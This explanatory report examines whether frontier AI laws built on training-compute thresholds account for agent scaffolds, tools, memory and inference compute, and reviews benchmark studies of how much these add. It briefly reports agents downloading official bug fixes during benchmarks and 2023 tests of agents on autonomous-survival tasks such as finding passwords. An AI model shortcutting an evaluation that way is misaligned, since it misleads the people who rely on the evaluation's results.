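# Agentic scaffolding, tool access and autonomy in frontier AI statutes

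## What do frontier AI laws attach to, and what is added to a model after training?

Frontier AI laws put safety and disclosure requirements on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first American one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Coverage under all of these laws depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold for its most capable category is 10^25, a tenth of that.

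Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which pursue a goal over several steps with the help of software around the model. This software and the tools and permissions that come with it are added after training, often by a different company. They can make a model considerably more capable without changing the count of training operations.

### How a model comes to exist

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training software then feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of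 a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model is very good at continuing text but still not much use as an assistant.

Developers deal with that in a second stage, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things Anthropic's models learn during reinforcement learning. The weights stay fixed after training stops, and running the finished model on new inputs is called inference.

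Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active weights, meaning those used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations make the prediction and the other four calculate the corrections. A model with one trillion active weights and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations to train, or almost exactly 10^26. Inference needs no corrections, so it takes only about two operations per weight for each token. Those operations are inference compute, which is separate from the training total on which the thresholds are based.

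### One agent fixing one bug

Suppose an accounting program crashes whenever someone renews a contract dated 29 February. A programmer starts a coding agent in the repository, the folder that holds the program's source code, and asks it to find and fix the bug.

The programmer's request goes first to the scaffold, also called a harness, which is ordinary software between the programmer and the model. The scaffold adds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any notes from earlier sessions, then sends the combined text to the model. A model by itself can only produce output and cannot open a file, so its first output is a line in an agreed format that specifies a search of the repository for the word "renew". The scaffold detects the format, runs the search, adds the results below the earlier text and sends it all back to the model.

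That loop repeats for the rest of the job. In its second output, the model requests one of the files the search found. In its third, it writes a small test that renews a 29 February contract, plus a command to run it. The test crashes, and the error message, now part of the text, points to a line of code that adds one to the year, producing a date that does not exist. The model rewrites that line in its next output. The new test passes, but an older one breaks because another part of the program relied on the old behaviour. Both tests succeed after two more rounds. Finally, the model produces a summary with no tool request, and the scaffold stops.

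The search function, file editor and code runner in this story are tools. Tool use means that a model calls outside software, and a scaffold can also give the model access to a web browser, a customer database or the company's email account.

During the session, the model also produced a request to save a note that the tests only work if the database is already running. The scaffold wrote the note to a file, which it will load at the start of next week's session. This file is the agent's memory. It is separate from the model's weights, so deleting it doesn't change the model.

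Autonomy is how far and how long the agent acts without a person approving its steps. Here it depends largely on the scaffold's settings. With the same model and tools, the scaffold can be set to pause before every command until the programmer clicks "allow", or to run the whole loop overnight and send the repaired program straight to customers.

At the end of the job every weight has the value it had at the start.

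### What changes the weights and what does not

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its main training run. Developers often use "post-training" more narrowly, to mean only the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stage. How the statutes treat a technique depends largely on whether it changes the model's weights.

Reinforcement learning on thousands of repair jobs like the one above changes an existing model's weights and uses training operations that can be added to the total. The state laws do add them, at least when the developer does the training. The loop, the search tool, the notes file and the permission to run overnight don't change the weights, so they add no training operations.

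An agent's skill can come from training or from what is added afterward, even though the distinction is clear on paper. Developers can run reinforcement learning inside a scaffold, so the model learns to call tools during training. The computation used for this counts as training compute. A scaffold that a customer attaches a month later adds no training compute, even if it improves the agent's performance about as much. Someone watching the agent fix a bug could not tell how much of its skill was in the weights.

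The coding agent's maker may be a downstream builder, a company that builds a product or an agent on a model someone else trained. It may never have trained a model of its own.

### Triggers and duties

A law's trigger is the condition that decides whether it applies, and its duties are what it then requires. In American banking law, for example, the trigger is holding $250 billion or more in assets, which makes a bank "systemically important". The duties are what the bank must then do under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

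Under the three state laws, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must, among other things, publish a report when it releases such a model. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, mainly to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

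A scaffold could matter to a law in two ways. Adding one might bring a model or its builder under the law. Or the law might already apply because of how the model was trained, and the developer might then have to consider scaffolds when assessing risks. A scaffold can matter in the second way without mattering in the first, so the claim that a law "covers agents" could mean either.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

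When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, compares four kinds of threshold a law could use: properties of the developer, such as headcount; the cost of building the model, with compute as one measure; the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities; and the model's impact, such as the number of people using it.

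A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, as it would to draw up a budget. Test results are available only once the model is finished, and user numbers only after its release. The timing matters because some duties cannot be met retroactively. A company that discovers after release that it is covered cannot go back and handle its training data differently. Compute is also fairly easy to count by accepted methods, and the data centre's operator may be able to check the figure. Larger training runs had for years produced more capable models, so policymakers also used compute as a stand-in for capability, potential for misuse, or later harm.

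Bommasani and colleagues still advised against using compute alone. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, the total does not measure how widely people use a model, and developers have been shifting computation from training to inference. They suggested using compute, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding companies to examine more closely.

The first of those worries now looks well founded. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that relays a clarification from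 McCandlish. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. IT之家 notes that the large developers mostly keep their figures secret. The hope that other parties could verify compute has therefore also gone mostly unmet so far.

The figure of 10^26 itself comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which used that number as the point above which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. By then the number had a life of its own, and CSIS traces the high training thresholds in American state bills back to it. (CSIS also expands the abbreviation FLOPs as operations "per second", a common slip. The threshold is a total, and the speed of the computers does not enter into it.)

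### The laws and their dates

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, the default date for California bills (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027 (text archived by AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

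Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, then signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026 (law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Some sources still describe the superseded version. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write that New York's law sets a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and a threshold of 100 people in its definition of catastrophe. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost minimum and sets the threshold at more than fifty people, as California does.

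Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect in two steps, and its framework duty and yearly independent audit do not apply until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes a common template across the three states, and the audit is the one large departure from it. Connecticut has adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds, but only for whistleblower protections, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

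The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10^25, the Act presumes "systemic risk" and imposes further duties, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone during the first year the duties applied, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It now has those powers and can also obtain access to a model to evaluate it, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal of November 2025, would delay the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems but, according to Lawfare's *How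 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, does not directly affect enforcement against model providers.

| Law | Start dates | Administered by | Penalties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General sues; up to $1 million per violation | AGORA; Future of Privacy Forum |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General sues; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | New York State Senate |
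| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Attorney General sues; same maximums as New York | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Commission fines; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | WSGR; Soares |

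If a law applies to a model because of how it was trained, do its triggers or duties also cover the scaffolds, tools, memory and autonomy that people add later?

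## How much do scaffolds, tools and memory raise what a model can do?

The best-known attempt to put a number on this dates from December 2023, when the strongest public model was GPT-4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, went through published papers on improving finished models and estimated how much extra training would have had the same effect. They sorted the methods into five types:

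- tool enhancements, which teach a model to use outside software such as a web browser;
- prompting enhancements, which change the text the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved examples;
- scaffolding enhancements, which are programs that structure the model's reasoning or pass information between copies of it, as agents do;
- solution-choice enhancements, which generate several answers and pick one;
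- data enhancements, which produce better examples for fine-tuning.

### Improvement measured in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz are not the same amount of progress, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit. They chose training compute. First, take a model trained with C operations and record its score. Then add the enhancement and record the new, higher score. Finally, estimate C′, the number of operations it would take to train a model of the same family that reaches the higher score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio:

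compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a scaffold has a gain of 5 on some task. With it, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations does that task as well as an unscaffolded model trained with 10^26, but the first model's training compute is still well below the American threshold.

Toolformer, a research model from 2023, illustrates the estimate. Its makers fine-tuned an existing model with about six billion weights to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Fine-tuning on roughly 260 million tokens took about 10^19 operations by the 6 × N × D rule, less than a thousandth of the 1.5 × 10^22 used to train the original model. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, a much larger model that had taken about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. The gain was therefore at least 3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22,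 or about 20. This is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, and nobody had trained a model that exactly matched it. On a different set of questions, the largest model Toolformer beat gave a lower bound of only 7. On translation the tools made no significant difference, so the gain was 1.

Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, reports that some enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, at under 1% of the cost. That range is not the value of "scaffolding", though people often quote it that way.

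Davidson and colleagues relied on results from papers whose authors had a reason to pick tests that flattered their methods, and ran no experiments themselves. In some cases the larger model used for comparison had been trained inefficiently, which made the enhancement look better than it was. When Davidson and colleagues used data from newer models to redo their estimate for prompting a model to reason step by step, the gain was much smaller. They also warned that an enhancement's gain can rise or fall as models grow, and that gains from several enhancements probably don't multiply. Each figure applies to one task and to the models of that time.

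The paper also mixes methods that change a model's weights with methods that don't. Toolformer, for example, was fine-tuned to use tools. Only three of the gains in the paper's summary table come from methods with no fine-tuning. Two are prompting methods, and the third is an agent called LATS, which writes several candidate programs, tests them, and uses the results to decide which to develop further. GPT-3.5 running inside LATS beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute to achieve it.

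For scaffolds in the strict sense, the 2023 evidence is one comparison between two models whose training compute nobody outside OpenAI knew. Davidson and colleagues explain that they had so little because a bare model can't browse the web or run code, however long it is trained, so no value of C′ exists for most agent tasks. They list an agent that plays Minecraft and another that operated laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals, but don't quantify the gain for either.

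### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

Later experiments mostly run the same model in two or more scaffolds and report the difference in percentage points rather than in compute. One of the largest differences comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline.

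OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an ARC Prize benchmark in November 2026, according to *Results*, ARC Prize's table of scores. It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

An experiment from July explains most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, and OpenAI's engineers read through its attempts to find out why. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action, but the standard harness discarded it after every move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of that too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings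 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletions with summaries, a technique called compaction, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways itself. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run on games that the public cannot see in full:

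| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

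Longer reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapted one, where the agent kept its notes in order and needed less reasoning. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness, and cost less to run.

Whether this counts as a 30-point gain from a scaffold or as the removal of a handicap depends on the baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that comparisons between companies are fair only without provider-specific settings. OpenAI replies that its own products keep the reasoning and that its models learned to work that way during training. The adapted figure is clearly the better guide to what a customer could do with Astra. But it is weak evidence that an outsider's engineering adds 30 points,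 because both settings were already part of the interface OpenAI sells.

One report describes an outsider doing much more than that. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Strands' open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The scores are comparable only if Strands ran the same games as ARC Prize, which publishes some games for practice and withholds others. If it did, a free harness accounts for the gain.

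### Fixing software

Coding is where researchers have done the most careful work, and there the differences shrink as the experiments improve.

Some individual comparisons show large differences between scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collect this and other cases, including swings of up to 48 points for one model on a small benchmark. They point out that such gaps are far bigger than the 2 to 4 points that papers present as a meaningful advance in models.

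Agents' scores also vary between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that ten such runs of one model in one scaffold have differed by as much as 6 points. For their own experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source product), and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program whose only tool lets the model type commands. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. Liu and Han then reran the same combinations of model and scaffold to measure how much the results varied by chance.

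On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. No harness performed better than the others across the seven models. On 445 easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends about twenty times as much standing instruction text with every step.

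The choice of harness did matter for some models. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The harness affected cost most consistently, though that effect also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks were solved.

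Liu and Han also removed single tools. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It stayed within one task of those scores without its file-editing tools, without the command line, or in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. A capable model that loses one tool finds another way to do the task, so removing tools one at a time will make each of them look dispensable. The experiment gives little evidence about how a model would perform with no tools.

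Web access was the most powerful tool in the study because it let models look up the answer. In early runs with an internet connection, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection. That was right for a benchmark of skill, but an agent at work keeps its connection, and looking up the answer is a good way to fix a bug.

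In other comparisons, too, the scaffold mattered less than the model or the task. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a task was solved, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds were compared, and one model still lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one of the scaffolds.

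METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's own general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. To check whether a difference was more than luck, METR repeatedly resampled the results at random and counted how often each scaffold won. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. METR notes that companies build these products for sessions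 in which a person checks in often, while its tests have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

All of these null results compare one working scaffold with another. Even mini-SWE-agent runs the loop, carries out commands and returns their output. The experiments show that the elaborate parts of a commercial coding agent add little to the basic parts, at least for fixing bugs with a recent model. They don't measure how much the basic parts add, though a model clearly can't repair a repository if it can't open a file.

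### Research and office work

Differences are even larger outside software repair, in fields where harness makers have had less time to converge on what works. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests the analysis of biological data that record where in a tissue each gene is active. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a slightly modified minimal harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, a harness for this kind of work. The gains came mainly on tasks that required many steps and some programming.

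Opus 4.5 did not do detectably better in Claude Code than in a simpler alternative on METR's tasks, but it scored nearly ten points higher on both SWE-bench Pro and *SpatialBench*. The alternative wasn't the same program in every comparison, which probably explains some of the spread. Any estimate of how much Claude Code improves Opus 4.5 therefore needs to specify the task and the alternative.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop; a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles; and one that writes a plan before carrying it out. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace fixed the predictions and the analysis before running any tests, which is still rare in this field. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on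 the harder questions, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5 on the same questions.

The 28-point gap excludes runs broken by a software fault; if they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so a planner and a rater may partly have replaced thinking that the models would otherwise have done themselves.

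Two smaller results differ on how much the scaffold matters. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested two models on investment banking tasks in three harnesses and found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of the work and a large effect on how long it took. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold in a test of retail customer service, and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 to 0.400. That drop is four tasks out of fifteen, each attempted once, so it could easily be noise.

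A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent the ranking of models is across scaffolds, on a scale where a higher number means more consistent. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain. If a new scaffold lets an agent do three tasks it couldn't do before but makes it fail three it used to solve, its average score won't change, even though a safety evaluator would want to know about the new abilities.

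None of these experiments covers offensive hacking, building weapons or the other dangers that frontier AI laws name, and results from bug fixing may not carry over to these dangers. An intrusion takes many dependent steps in an unfamiliar system, so it may resemble ARC-AGI-3 or the long *SpatialBench* tasks more than a repair in a well-documented repository, though this comparison is a guess.

### Why points don't convert into compute

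A lawmaker could count a scaffold as extra compute and add it to the total if score gains, such as the 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 or the 9.5 on SWE-bench Pro, could be converted into training operations. That conversion requires a curve showing how scores on the same test rise as developers train similar models with more operations, and the curve is different for every test.

Davidson and colleagues had enough data in a few cases to estimate how much extra training compute would produce the same gain. In one case, an improved method of training a checker for mathematics answers added 8 points. On the same test, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, a model with about ten times the compute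 of another scored 15 points higher. An 8-point gain there would be equivalent to 10^(8/15), or about 3.4 times the compute, less than half the figure for the mathematics test.

The assumption that every doubling of training compute adds the same number of points can also fail badly. It gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark for a model fine-tuned on scientific papers and allowed to vote among many answers, a figure Davidson and colleagues themselves thought implausible. Scores flatten near the top of a benchmark and often near the bottom. Where extra training compute hardly raises the score, the formula gives even a trivial enhancement an enormous gain, because it divides by how much compute helps.

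GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so its ability might be just enough for that score or far beyond it, and there is no single C′ to estimate. There is also no published curve for current models. Companies mostly keep their training compute secret, and successive models differ in their algorithms and data as well as their compute, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of more compute.

### Whether the gains last

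One view is that scaffolds are temporary, because each new model learns to do unaided what the last one needed a scaffold to do. On this view, regulators who worry about scaffolds are worrying about something the next training run will make redundant. Step-by-step reasoning fits this view well. In 2023 it was an enhancement that users had to prompt for, but OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer. Tool use has also become a standard part of training, after requiring special fine-tuning in Toolformer.

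*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gathers SWE-bench scores that suggest the same trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% in the weakest scaffold to 53.6% in the strongest, a spread of 20 points, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, but the share of failures removed by moving from the worst scaffold to the best also fell, from 30% for the older model to 16% for the newer ones. The figures come from different teams, and the newer range combines two models, so the real narrowing could be larger or smaller. There is clearer evidence that the models themselves improved, since one scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Opus 4.

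Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that tested 35 consecutive releases of one coding harness on a fixed model. The releases brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled the number of tokens used.

Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models in the experiment, gained the most from structure on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This result is suggestive at best, because reasoning was switched off and the tools were not matched. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools and larger ones succeeded.

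On ARC-AGI-3, both newer models and an adapted harness raised scores substantially. In the standard harness, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, a much larger gain than GPT-5.6 Sol had got from a change of settings. The adapted harness still added 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This gap narrowed only because the standard score rose while the adapted score was already at or near the maximum.

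A model that absorbs the skill of using a particular scaffold can also come to depend on that scaffold. Liu and Han cite experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on the records of one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. OpenAI similarly says that its models did badly on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that removed their past reasoning, because they had learned to work with that reasoning in view.

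The two views are mostly about different things. Scaffolds supply know-how, such as when to plan, how to split up a job and when to check the result. They also supply access to files, a command line, the web, a customer's database or notes from last week. Training can put the know-how into the weights, and the coding results suggest that for common software work much of it is already there. Somebody still has to connect the model to something like a company's email account, though training can make the model better at using it.

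Better models gain more from access to tools. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of four agent designs on tasks an AI would need to do to survive on its own. The agents could generally search a computer for a password, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet. Three years later, mini-SWE-agent gives a model little more than a loop and a command line. In Liu and Han's experiment, one of the smaller Qwen models solved 13 to 15 of the 45 hardest bugs with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37.

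## Can computation spent during use replace computation spent in training?

Scaffolds work partly by adding computation. LATS, for example, increases inference 80-fold. If developers could always gain ability this way, a model trained with 10^25 operations could do the same work as one trained with 10^26, and a law that counts only training computation would not account for the added ability.

### Three ways to spend more on a fixed model

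The simplest way to spend more computation during use is to let the model write more before it answers. A model that reasons for 50,000 tokens uses roughly 100 times as much computation as one that answers in 500, and it can use the extra tokens to work through intermediate steps and start again after a mistake. With more computation, an agent can also go through more rounds of taking an action and processing the result.

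A developer can also run many separate attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But something has to pick out the right attempt. Tests can do that for a computer program, but medical advice has no such check. A majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one, which is unlikely when only 5% of attempts are right. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call longer reasoning "sequential" scaling and repeated attempts "parallel" scaling.

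When many agents divide a task, each works for a long time while the others work in parallel. They share what they find, so one agent can start from another's partial result.

Computation during use can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, had an Elo rating of about 3,055 when its trained network chose moves without search, roughly the level of a human professional. When the same network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, its rating was 5,185, far above any human. But Go is close to an ideal case for this method because its rules determine who has won.

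### Why Ord thinks training thresholds weaken

The AlphaGo Zero figures come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, who uses a rule of thumb to compare the two kinds of spending:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That increase is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would therefore perform almost like one trained with 10^27 operations.

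The 0.7 is a rough middle value. Ord cites research suggesting that increasing inference compute tenfold is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 3 to 10. With the lower figure, the model in the example only just reaches 10^26, and with the higher figure it reaches 10^28.

A user can save extra inference for the few tasks that matter, even though nobody would pay 10,000 times the normal price for every query. More training, by contrast, makes a model better at everything and costs the same whatever people use it for. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) presents a later and milder version of the argument, with the example of someone looking for information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, who needs high performance on only a small number of tasks.

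The main limit on replacing training computation with computation during use is that the gains plateau. Repeated attempts don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving, and longer reasoning stops helping once the model starts repeating itself. Ord thinks a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it.

Post-training can move the plateau. Reinforcement learning rewards long chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, so the model learns to check its work and try other approaches. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra inference would have improved either one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes some of Ord's figures but agrees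 that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference made possible before, largely because they learn to make good use of longer outputs.

The state laws count a developer's own reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the inference that this training makes useful. The training can be a large part of the total. Ord estimates that post-training for xAI's Grok 4 took around 10^26 operations, roughly enough to reach the threshold by itself.

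In his first version, Ord wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. In the second, he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" them, and that lawmakers need not abandon them. The most capable models will probably still be the ones with the most training, and those models benefit from extra inference too. That is a good reason to expect a threshold to cover the very best systems, but a model well below the threshold could still be good enough for one dangerous task.

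### An exchange rate from public test results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked Ord's argument against published benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates strict limits on training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

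A model trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 14 times the tokens to match one trained with the full amount. Ruiloba Portilla gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is only about 1.2. If the same rate held for another step, a model trained with 10^24 operations would need about 200 times the tokens to match one trained with 10^26. Ord's rule gives about 700 times for the same gap.

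The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Each figure comes from averaging the ten best runs within a range of training compute and a range of token use. The runs mix companies and release dates, so differences in algorithms and data are in there too.
- For most closed models, the training compute is an outsider's estimate.
- The unit is tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer operations for each one. If developers scale weights and data equally, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times the weights, so 14 times the tokens is only about 4.5 times the operations.
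- Both groups could reach 70%. The rate can't be applied to a score that the smaller models never reach.

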